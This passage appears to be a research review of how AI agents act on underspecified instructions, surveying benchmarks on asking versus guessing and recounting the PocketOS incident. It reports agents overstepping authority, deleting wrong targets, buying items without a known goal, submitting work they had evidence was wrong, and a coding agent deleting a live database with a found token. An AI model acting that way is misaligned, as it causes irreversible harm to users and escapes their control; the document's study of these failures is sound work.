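An agent can sometimes complete a task even when the request is missing a detail. *LHAW*, published in February 2026, therefore tests each shortened request by having agents attempt it several times without asking questions. A language model first identifies removable pieces of the original request and deletes one or two of them. The resulting task counts as "outcome-critical" if the agents always fail, "divergent" if they sometimes succeed, and "benign" if they always succeed. The method discards requests that have become different tasks, as when "users aged 18 to 34" becomes "users".

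This produced 285 tasks, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The categories describe what agents do, not whether the request is open to more than one interpretation. A shortened request counts as benign when every agent happens to interpret it as the original author did, even if another user could have meant something else by it.

The table shows what share of 100 of these tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts. These 100 tasks come from MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use.

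| Model | Full tasks | Shortened, no questions | Shortened, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The three models scored 100% because the researchers kept only tasks that these models could complete. They also chose half of the shortened tasks because agents had failed them, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how often ordinary gaps matter. The recovery is more informative. By asking, the models regained 21 to 32 percentage points, but none got back to its original score.

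On software tasks, most models asked much less. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its attempts, and its success stayed at 79% whether or not it could ask. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask. How often an agent asks therefore depends on both the model and the kind of work.

GPT-5.2 also asked too much. A language model judge found unnecessary clarification in 38% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included a question. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking, but GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question. The Gemini models were more likely to ask too little, and the judge found this fault in 31% of the Gemini 3 Flash attempts that included a question.

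Sonnet 4.5 also asked fewer questions when the prompt described a busier user. It asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when the user was waiting to answer, but 124 when the user was a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. It asked most about outcome-critical tasks with the waiting user (0.99 times per attempt) and least about benign tasks with the executive (0.22 times). It makes sense to ask a busy user fewer questions, but the gain in partial progress on the tasks also fell from 25.6 points to 16.7, so the model dropped some questions that mattered.

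Vague wording can be harder for agents than a complete omission. If a request names no file, the gap may be obvious, but an agent that reads "the file" or "the stale branch" may confidently pick one, because the phrase sounds as if it identifies something.

*LHAW* doesn't measure false alarms on fully specified tasks. Its benign tasks come closest, but they too are missing information that a cautious agent might reasonably ask about.

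### Gaps that appear during the work

A gap may also become visible only after the agent has started. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 such tasks, half software changes and half database queries. People modified each task to contain three to five "blockers", which are missing details, ambiguous requests or contradictions that prevent a correct solution. In one database task, the user wants to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick".

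The agent can ask a simulated person for help. If its question targets a blocker, the reply resolves that blocker. Otherwise the reply is only "irrelevant question". The benchmark, known as HiL-Bench, scores asking with two quantities. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent's questions resolve, and precision is the share of its questions that are relevant. Ask-F1 combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

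The Ask-F1 formula prevents an agent from scoring well by asking about everything. An agent that resolves four of five blockers but asks 50 questions has 80% recall and only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The next table shows the share of tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then with blockers and the chance to ask.

| Model | Database, complete | Database, with blockers | Blockers resolved | Software, complete | Software, with blockers | Blockers resolved |
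|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 69% | 12% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 88% | 7% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 64% | 2% | 31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 72% | 3% | 26% |

The fall in task success makes agents look worse at detecting gaps than they are, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If an agent had a 62% chance of resolving each of four blockers, independently, it would resolve all four in only 15% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would have a 38% chance of resolving all four at least once, which happens to be Opus 4.6's score on the database tasks. Recall is a fairer measure, but it is still low, with no model resolving even 40% of the blockers in the software tasks.

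Low recall had different causes in different models. GPT-5.3 Codex asked only 1.5 questions per software task, and 69% of them were relevant. Opus 4.6 asked 4.7, but only 28% were relevant. Opus's best Ask-F1 was 62%, on the database tasks, where it asked about as many questions but a much larger share of them were relevant.

Elfeki and colleagues also tested Opus 4.6 on the database tasks without access to the database, giving it only the written request and the chance to ask questions. Its recall fell from more than 60% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself. This result, like the stale-branch case, supports running a detector again before each consequential step.

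Agents that noticed a problem didn't always ask about it. An automated judge examined 20 of Opus 4.6's database failures in which the agent had pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In 8 of them, the agent submitted its work despite explicit evidence that it was wrong, even though it could have asked. The sample is small, but Kirichenko and colleagues similarly saw models express doubt in their reasoning and then answer anyway.

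HiL-Bench deliberately excludes gaps that a competent engineer could fill by guessing or looking around, so it does not reward good inference. Because every task contains blockers, the precision score counts irrelevant questions but does not measure how often agents ask when nothing is missing.

### How much the harness matters

The HiL-Bench experiments ran every model in the same simple harness. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, repeated the test with commercial coding agents and newer models. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, completed 7% of the tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, completed 3%. Both agents have a built-in tool for asking the user questions but rarely used it. In some cases, the harness discouraged or prevented questions once the agent moved from planning to writing code.

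The researchers then added a separate tool for asking questions and detailed instructions about when to ask. The best instructions raised Codex's success rate to 53% and its questions per attempt from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code's success rate reached only 15%. Codex responded most to a warning that it would fail if it didn't ask, while Claude Code responded more when the instructions no longer let it treat patterns in the existing code as an answer.

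These gains may not carry over to ordinary work. An agent that isn't allowed to infer anything from the code would have to ask about many things that a user would expect it to work out. That strategy suits a test in which every task has several gaps that the code can't fill. Trinh and colleagues measured whether questions were relevant, but not how often the revised agents would interrupt a user whose request was already complete.

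### Acting without a readable task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested a much more extreme gap. They stopped agents partway through tasks in a simulated household, a simulated science laboratory and an online shop. They then replaced the task description with "xxxx" but left the history, the current situation and the available actions unchanged. They told each agent in the prompt that it could either act or ask a question. The table shows how often the agents acted.

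| Model | Household | Science | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

The models acted most often when the situation suggested an obvious next step. In the household, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when there was such a step, such as when it had picked up an object and reached a closed safe. It acted in 28.9% of responses when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

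Many responses mentioned the missing task and carried on anyway. DeepSeek acted 960 times in the shop and acknowledged the gap in 920 of those responses. A language model used as a judge classified all 920 actions as dependent on the missing details. In another case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the user's goal was missing and that it had just chosen grey curtains, then bought them.

When Qwen3-8B acknowledged the missing task in the household environment, about half of its actions either gathered information or made sense under several possible goals, so not every action was a mistake. Earlier steps are also some evidence of what the user wants, since they came from attempts at the original task. But those steps are a poor basis for a purchase, and the model could have asked first. Agents can therefore detect a gap, describe it and still not flag it before acting. Liu and colleagues deliberately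 made the missing information obvious, so the test provides little evidence on whether agents can detect subtler gaps. It also can't measure false alarms, because every task description was missing.

### Do lucky guesses explain the silence?

Elfeki and colleagues blame the way developers train and test agents. Most benchmarks supply complete instructions and score only the finished work, so an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores the same as one that asks about it.

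Suppose a training task's instructions leave out a detail the agent needs, and the agent earns 1 point for a correct result and 0 for anything else. If its guesses are right 30% of the time, it earns 0.3 points on average by guessing. If nobody is there to answer, it earns 0 by stopping to ask. A wrong guess also earns 0, however much damage it would do in real use, so such training favours guessing even when the guess is probably wrong.

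*LHAW* provides good evidence that guesses can succeed in this way. Sonnet 4.5 completed 79% of the paper's shortened software tasks at least once without asking anything. Some apparent guesses may be recalled solutions. Elfeki and colleagues avoided SWE-Bench Verified because leading models had memorised many of its problems. Training that scored only results would reward both guessing and recall.

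Evidence that these rewards caused agents not to ask is weaker. Kirichenko and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation, because abstention on questions with missing context had already fallen while the model was learning to imitate examples.

Liu and colleagues offer another possible explanation for this earlier drop. In many demonstrations, a model can predict the next action from the current situation without using the task description. For example, if someone has selected every option on a product page, the next action is probably to buy. The researchers trained seven models on demonstrations with complete task descriptions and found that the models' attention shifted from the description toward the current situation as training went on.

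Attention alone doesn't show what a model uses, so the researchers also replaced the task with one that called for a different action. For instance, the new task might ask for a red item instead of a blue one. In most settings, the models chose the action that fit the original task more often as training continued. They learned this from correct demonstrations, not lucky guesses. Reinforcement learning on one small model had a similar effect.

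The harness also affects how often agents ask. Codex asked much more often when given new instructions and a different tool, even though the model was the same. Rewards for finished work don't stop every model from asking questions. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts on MCP-Atlas, although its developer presumably also trained it to complete tasks.

Rewarding only results probably contributes to the problem, but nobody has yet shown how much. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same mixture of complete and incomplete tasks and reward only one for asking.

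### Separating detection from coding

One remedy is to have a second agent look for gaps while the first writes the code. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this in *Ask or Assume?*, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on shortened SWE-Bench Verified reports. A main agent explored the project and edited the code, while an "intent agent" watched the work for signs of missing information. Together they resolved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent.

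Unlike an ordinary coding agent, the single agent was prompted at every turn to check for missing information and ask if it found any. An agent that received the shortened reports and could not ask resolved 54.8%. Prompting one agent to check and ask added 6.4 percentage points, and splitting the work between two agents added another 8.2. This is fairly good evidence that splitting the work helps, although some of the gain may come from the second agent's extra computation.

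*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article on a June 2026 revision of the study, reports that the two-agent system asked mostly in the early and middle stages of the work, while the single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it had probably already committed to an approach.

With Sonnet 4.5, the two-agent system asked questions on 68.8% of the reports. It resolved 76.9% of the rest, and the agent that couldn't ask resolved almost the same share of those reports (77.6%). The system was therefore fairly good at not asking when the agent could manage without help. With Kimi K2.6, it asked questions on 87% of the reports and used nearly three times as many questions per report, but its overall success rate was the same.

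These figures don't measure false alarms on complete reports, because all the reports had details removed. They also don't show how many useful questions the system failed to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this approach often misses necessary questions. Its method searches widely for possible questions, then filters them to keep those whose answers would change how the program behaves. This filter is close to the sufficiency criterion.

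With four models and a limit of five questions, *CONTRA* scored higher on F1 than ClarifyGPT, a simple prompt, and Edwards and Schuster's approach. The score penalises irrelevant and redundant questions, but it doesn't measure how often a method asks questions when the task is already fully specified.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (July 2026) traces an agent's actions back to the user's request. In the stale branch example, deleting a third, active branch would have no support in the request. Deleting the unmerged branch is a harder case, because "the stale branch" supports deleting the merged one equally well. A check for underdetermination would therefore have to compare the request's support for each action with its support for the alternatives.

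This kind of check could also raise false alarms about necessary steps that users rarely mention, such as downloading the latest version of the project before looking at its branches. To measure these false alarms, researchers would have to run the check on complete requests in which every step was legitimate.

### Training agents to ask useful questions

Instead of adding a second agent to look for gaps, developers can reward a model for asking. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, the clarifier, to help agents with simulated customer-service tasks. After each action, the clarifier sees the result and decides whether to ask the customer something. Its reward is

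*R* = (1/*L*) [log P(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log P(*G* | *x*)],

where *G* is the text of the customer's true goal, *L* its length in tokens, *x* the conversation so far, *Q* the question and *A* the reply. The reward measures how much the exchange raises the probability that the model gives to the true goal. If the average log-probability per token rises from −1.2 to −1.0, for example, the reward is 0.2. Silence earns zero, and a question that only adds distracting text can earn less than zero.

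Unlike the expected information gain that Kobalczyk and colleagues calculate before asking, this reward scores the reply the clarifier actually received. Computing it requires knowing the true goal during training, but the clarifier doesn't need the goal afterwards. The simulated customer was also made to reveal details only in response to specific questions. Otherwise, the clarifier could have earned rewards by asking something generic.

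The clarifier was trained on shop tasks and tested on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table shows each agent's average success rate across the two sets of tasks.

| Agent | No clarifier | Larger, untrained clarifier | Trained clarifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4% | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7% | 34.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 39.6% | 39.7% |
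| GLM-4-32B | 15.0% | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| Average | 23.6% | 23.0% | 27.3% |

The trained clarifier improved every agent and intervened an average of 1.2 times per task, compared with 2.6 times for the untrained one. The gains were small, averaging 5.4 points on the airline tasks, or fewer than three tasks in 50. Some cases also left little room for improvement. The Qwen3-8B agent succeeded only 18% of the time even when it received the customer's full goal at the start, so most of its failures weren't caused by missing information about the goal.

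A comparison of rewards supports the design. Qwen3-8B's success fell to 13.2% when a language model scored the quality of the questions instead, and to 12.8% when the researchers rewarded a high probability for the true goal after the exchange without subtracting the probability before it. The second reward can be high even when a question adds nothing, because the conversation may have already made the goal clear.

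Deng and colleagues counted the clarifier's questions but did not report how many were unnecessary. The reward discourages distracting questions, but it can still favour questions about facts that don't affect the action. For instance, a customer's reason for returning a jacket might make the goal text more probable, even if the shop accepts returns for any reason.

HiL-Bench includes a training experiment with a simpler reward. The researchers gave Qwen3 32B 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a bonus equal to the share of blockers it found. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked more relevant questions, found more blockers and completed more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

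This transfer suggests that the model learned something general about asking. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that it learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve by itself. But every training and test task contained blockers, so the model could instead have learned that asking is usually worthwhile, without learning to recognise a complete task. Under this reward, even without the bonus, a question raises the reward on average if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. Including complete tasks in both training and testing would separate the two explanations.

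Liu and colleagues tried to make models depend more on the task description. Their method compares how well the model predicts a demonstrated response under the original task and under a similar but different one. It penalizes the model if the gap becomes smaller than it was before training. Qwen3-8B's average success rate on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%, and the model repeated unsuitable actions less often after the task changed. The researchers didn't test whether it also became more likely to ask when the task was missing, or to ask needlessly when it was complete.

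## What agents do when they act on an underdetermined instruction

Some newer benchmarks check exactly what an agent changed in the user's files and services, which counting questions and finished tasks doesn't show. For example, an agent that deletes three other branches along with the right one has still finished the task.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built one called UnderSpecBench. Its tasks come from the routine work of running software, such as restarting a service, silencing an alert or deleting stale branches. There are 69 families of tasks, and the researchers based each one on a real incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documentation. Every family has a fixed environment and one correct action. Only the wording of the request changes, in three ways:

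- **The action** has four levels of clarity. The clearest requests state exactly what to do. The others remove context and add hints that the agent is working in production, the live system that customers use.
- **The target** also has four levels. The clearest requests give one object's full name, while the vaguest use phrases such as "the old one" that fit several objects.
- **The reach of the consequences** has two levels. The request places the operation either in a contained setting or on a shared or live system, where a mistake would affect other people and nobody could undo it.

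Combining these levels gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts in all. The agents worked in isolated containers and could run commands without approval.

### Safe success, wrong target and excessive scope

After each run, a program compares the environment with its original state and checks the agent's commands. A run is a "safe success" if the agent made only the intended change. It is labeled "wrong target" if the agent changed some other object, and "excessive scope" if the agent acted more broadly or destructively than the task needed.

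Suppose the user wants only the merged branch deleted. If the agent deletes the unmerged branch instead, the fault is a wrong target. If it deletes the merged branch with a command that also wipes other data, the fault is excessive scope, and may be a wrong target as well. Ji and colleagues call a run with either fault an overstep.

The agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract leaves out the condition that the agent acted, but the introduction includes it and the detailed results confirm it. Claude Code, for example, overstepped in 27.0% of all its runs and succeeded safely in 21.4%, so it acted in 48.4%. Dividing 27.0 by 48.4 gives 55.8%.

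| Agent and model | Safe success, all runs | Overstep, all runs | Overstep, runs with an action | Asked a question, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

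When these agents acted, they overstepped more than half the time. This rate doesn't predict how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because three quarters of the prompts had a weakened description of the target. The models are also fairly small and no longer new.

Haiku acted on far fewer prompts than DeepSeek, but about the same share of its actions were oversteps. This suggests that Haiku did not hold back mainly on the prompts it was likely to get wrong, since doing so should have lowered that share. The comparison is rough because the two models may also differ in how carefully they carry out clear requests.

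### Why an unclear target matters most

Unclear targets led to much more damage than unclear actions. The next table compares the two ends of each scale, using only runs in which an agent acted.

| What changed in the request | Safe success | Wrong target | Excessive scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, from clearest to vaguest | 67.9% to 8.6% | 9.6% to 75.1% | 31.4% to 87.0% |
| Action, from clearest to vaguest | 50.9% to 29.4% | 31.9% to 50.4% | 47.3% to 66.3% |
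| Consequences, from contained to shared | 42.4% to 43.0% | 37.3% to 37.6% | 54.9% to 54.3% |

An agent can often work out a vague action if it knows the target. If a user asks it to "sort out old-login", a branch in the repository, the agent can see that the branch is merged and unused and guess that the user wants it deleted. But if the user says "delete the old one" and five branches are old, looking at the repository won't show which one the user means. Ji and colleagues found from the logs that when the target was unclear, agents usually picked a plausible one and went ahead.

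Agents acted slightly less often as the target became vaguer, on 70.9% of the prompts with the clearest targets and 59.5% of those with the vaguest. But the share of all runs that ended in an overstep rose from about 23% to 54%, because a much larger proportion of their actions were wrong.

Naming the target didn't prevent every overstep. With the clearest targets, about 32% of actions were oversteps, but fewer than 10% hit a wrong target, so most of the oversteps came from commands that did too much. With the vaguest targets, about 71% of actions both hit a wrong target and did too much.

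### Why high stakes barely reduce action

Agents acted on 65.5% of the prompts with contained consequences and 64.0% of those with far-reaching ones. An agent that weighs the expected loss from a mistake against the burden of asking should ask more often when the mistake would be more serious, but these agents hardly changed their behaviour.

Ji and colleagues suggest that when the target is vague, the agent can see the candidates, and the obvious question is which one the user means. From a mention of production, the agent can infer that a mistake would be serious, but not which fact is missing. This explanation fits the pattern of questions, although the researchers didn't test it directly. Agents asked more as the target became vaguer, while Claude Code asked on 42.0% of the prompts with contained consequences and 47.1% of the others.

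The design may also hide some of the effect. The requests with vaguer actions contain hints about production at both levels of consequences, which weakens the contrast between the levels. The environment stays the same, so an agent that checked it would find no new sign of danger. The result shows that agents respond weakly to warnings in the request, which isn't quite the same as ignoring real danger.

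Evidence from newer models points to the same conclusion, though. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorised, and built 286 tasks from them. For each task, they listed what counts as finishing it and which actions exceed the user's authority. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total.

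The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. The overall rate was nearly the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%).

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of stakes by comparing 91 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the unauthorised action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy, and in the other it wouldn't. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it was harmful and 20.8% when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the four models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash took the action clearly less often when it was harmful, in 17.9% of runs against 24.4%.

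These tasks don't all have underdetermined instructions, so the 19.2% combines two kinds of failure. In one case, a user asks for suggestions about which emails to archive or delete, and the agent deletes some itself. "Suggest" is fairly clear, so the agent has ignored a limit rather than misread an open request. In another, a user lets an agent consult a forum about a programming error, and the agent posts some of the user's sensitive code there. That is closer to the stale-branch problem, because "consult" might include posting a question.

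The rate also isn't an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues started from cases that had already gone wrong, which probably raises it. But they counted only the unauthorised actions on their list, so they would have missed any others.

In UnderSpecBench, excessive scope was most common in the areas where mistakes can spread furthest. The rate was 59.8% of all runs on tasks that control deployment and traffic, and 77.2% on tasks that manage infrastructure and monitoring. In the other seven areas, it was between 14.4% and 37.6%. Ji and colleagues attribute this to many of the riskier tasks going through shared settings, so an agent can start from the right object and still change how the whole system behaves. The figures are rough because each area has only seven or eight task families. But if the explanation is right, a clearer instruction would solve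 only part of the problem.

### Finishing the task while breaking its limits

An agent that is good at finishing tasks may still exceed its authority. Three of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested completed about 95% of their tasks. Across all the models, 19.1% of completed runs included an unauthorised action, almost the same as the rate for all runs. Across set-ups, completion rates had no correlation with how often agents exceeded their authority.

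The October 2026 benchmark *AM-Bench* helps show which gaps in an instruction stop agents from finishing and which lead them to break rules. It has 48 tasks, adapted from two existing benchmarks. Each task has one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The goal is the result the user wants, the context includes details such as which files to use, and the constraints are limits on what the agent may do. The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times on each version, for 20,160 runs in total.

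Task completion and compliance with the constraints were scored separately, and a run counted as successful only if it achieved both. Runs were always judged against the complete version of the task, even when the agent had received only part of it.

| Information in the request | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
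| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

A missing goal reduced success from 76.5% to 12.5%, mostly because agents left the work unfinished, though they still obeyed the constraints in 92.5% of runs. In one task, the complete request is to count the lines in a file. The version without a goal names the file but no desired result, so the agent can do little except ask.

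Stopping was therefore the right response in some of these unfinished runs. In a task about folder permissions, an agent read the policy, asked which settings the user wanted, and changed nothing. It received no reply, so the run counted as incomplete. But agents sometimes stopped without asking a question. In 141 runs without a goal, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness left 112 unfinished while obeying the constraints. It asked for clarification in 55 of those and did not ask in the other 57.

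Ambiguous context made agents use more tokens, an average of 181,000 per run compared with 107,000 when the request was complete. The researchers think agents may have used some of these tokens to find and compare possible sources.

When the constraints were missing, agents completed 77.5% of tasks, slightly more than with complete information, but none of the 2,880 runs satisfied every requirement. The test's design made the violations likely. In a meeting-scheduling task, for example, the complete request forbids the agent from opening protected profiles and "validation packets", and the tool descriptions include warnings that these contain private information. The version without constraints omits the warnings and includes the instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful".

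An agent that opens the packet follows the request's suggestion and fails for breaking a rule it was never given. The researchers' guidelines for writing this version allowed such suggestions in other tasks too. The zero therefore shows that agents use restricted material when the request suggests it. It doesn't show what they would do if the request left out the rule without suggesting they break it. It is also debatable whether judging agents by hidden requirements is fair.

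The version with ambiguous constraints is more informative. In the same scheduling task, it still forbids the agent from retrieving clearly secret material but describes the restricted tools as useful for the final submission, so the agent has a reason to doubt whether it may use them. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents complied in fewer than half of runs and asked in only 5.8%.

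### Which gaps lead to a question

Agents in *AM-Bench* asked for clarification roughly six times as often when the goal was missing as when the constraints were. As with the target and the stakes in UnderSpecBench, they asked most about the gap that made it hard to choose a next step. A missing goal can stop an agent from continuing, but an agent that doesn't know about a constraint can finish the task without noticing that it needed to ask.

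The harness also affected how often agents asked. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw, compared with 10.7% in Codex, 9.5% in NanoBot and 8.5% in OpenClaw. Without NullClaw, the harnesses differed less than the models did.

NullClaw's effect varied by model. The larger DeepSeek model asked questions in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%). Agents in NullClaw asked about 6 percentage points more often than the others when the request was complete, and 17 points more often when it wasn't. Some of the extra questions were therefore probably unnecessary, but most came when something was unclear or missing.

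Ji and colleagues saw a similar effect of the harness on Codex-5.1-mini. The model asked in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after analysing the task or describing a plan. They suspect the Codex harness makes asking easier by giving the model a tool for it, but they didn't test this.

*AM-Bench* did not answer agents' questions, so it could only estimate how much answers would have helped. When an agent asked a question during a run, the paper replaced that run's result with the average success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. For example, if an agent fails ten runs but asks a question in three of them, and succeeds 80% of the time with complete information, the estimate credits it with 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 successes.

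| Version | Observed success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

These estimates are probably too high because they assume that a single question, however poor, gets the agent all the missing information, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known everything from the start. In the earlier experiments with simulated users, agents often asked unhelpful questions or made poor use of the replies.

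Even so, answers would barely help when constraints are missing, because agents rarely ask about them. Answering questions would also change which harness performs best on the incomplete versions. Without answers, NullClaw's average success is 19.9%, below Codex's 22.2%. With answers, the estimates are 36.0% for NullClaw and 29.6% for Codex. A test that leaves questions unanswered therefore puts harnesses that encourage agents to ask at a disadvantage.

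Zhang and colleagues did provide a simulated user who replied. In 31.8% of runs, agents consulted this user before finishing. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). Across all models, agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user and 21.6% of the runs in which they did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area.

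Asking may well have helped, because the simulated user refused any unauthorised action the agent proposed. But the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked more often on tasks where they were less likely to overstep anyway. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same tasks with and without a way to ask. Asking wasn't enough by itself, since about one in seven of the agents that consulted the user still exceeded their authority.

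### The PocketOS database deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Ji and colleagues use the incident as an example of an underspecified instruction. They say the user wanted the agent to work only in staging, a test copy of the software, but the instruction didn't enforce that limit. Public evidence supports only part of their account.

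Railway, the company that hosted the database, is the best source for what the agent did. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account and reproduces the command. The agent found an access token on the user's computer. The token, which works like a password for software, gave access to everything in the PocketOS account. The agent used it to tell Railway's systems to delete the storage volume that held the live database, and they did so immediately.

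Someone deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. The agent used an older route that had no such delay and made the backups appear to be gone. Railway later recovered the data and added the delay to that route.

Why the agent did this is much less certain. Most of the explanation comes from Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, whose account appears in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Crane says the agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was working in staging when it had a problem with its login details. He says it decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a volume, using a token from an unrelated file, and that the project's settings contained explicit safety rules. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* describes the model and the staging task as reported, not confirmed.

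When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and had acted without permission. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible apology whether or not it describes what happened. Abdelwahab says the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step, but a hosting company sees the command an agent sends, not the reasoning behind it. Both sides also have a stake in the matter, since Crane blames Railway's safeguards and says he has contacted lawyers.

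At least three explanations fit the public facts. The instruction may have left open what the agent could do to fix the login problem. Even if the user's goal was clear, the agent may have wrongly believed that the volume belonged to staging. Or it may have broken a safety rule that plainly applied. Only the first involves an underdetermined instruction. Deciding between them would require the user's request, the safety rules and a full record of the agent's steps, which neither Abdelwahab nor Live Science provides.

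Railway's changes are useful whichever explanation is right. A 48-hour delay gives the user time to reverse a deletion. Railway also offers tokens that work in only one environment, and a token limited to staging would not have let the agent delete the live database.

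## Gaps that the instruction does not reveal

Suppose the user who wants the stale branch deleted works at a company where auditors have forbidden all deletions until the audit ends. The rule is in an email that the agent can't read, and the user doesn't mention it. The agent finds two stale branches and asks which one to delete. The user replies, "The merged one." Every goal on the agent's list now calls for the same action, so the agent deletes the branch and breaks the rule.

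The agent noticed a gap, asked a good question and used the reply. But its list of possible goals didn't include "delete the merged branch once the audit is over". The elimination test therefore showed agreement, and ten sampled plans would probably have agreed too.

A user at a company with no audit could have sent the same messages, so no detector that reads only the conversation and the repository can tell the two situations apart. If the agent added "an audit may forbid this" to its list, it would have to ask about audits before every deletion at every company. So the agent must judge which possibilities to include. This problem differs from contextual insufficiency because the agent could easily represent the audit rule if it thought of it.

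Robotics researchers have met the same problem. Dragan and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that robots that track their uncertainty still only estimate which of their hypotheses is correct, without checking whether any of them is. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her. The robot has no hypothesis about distance from people, so it treats the push as evidence about something else and changes its goal in a way she didn't intend. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the criticism to Inverse Reward Design.

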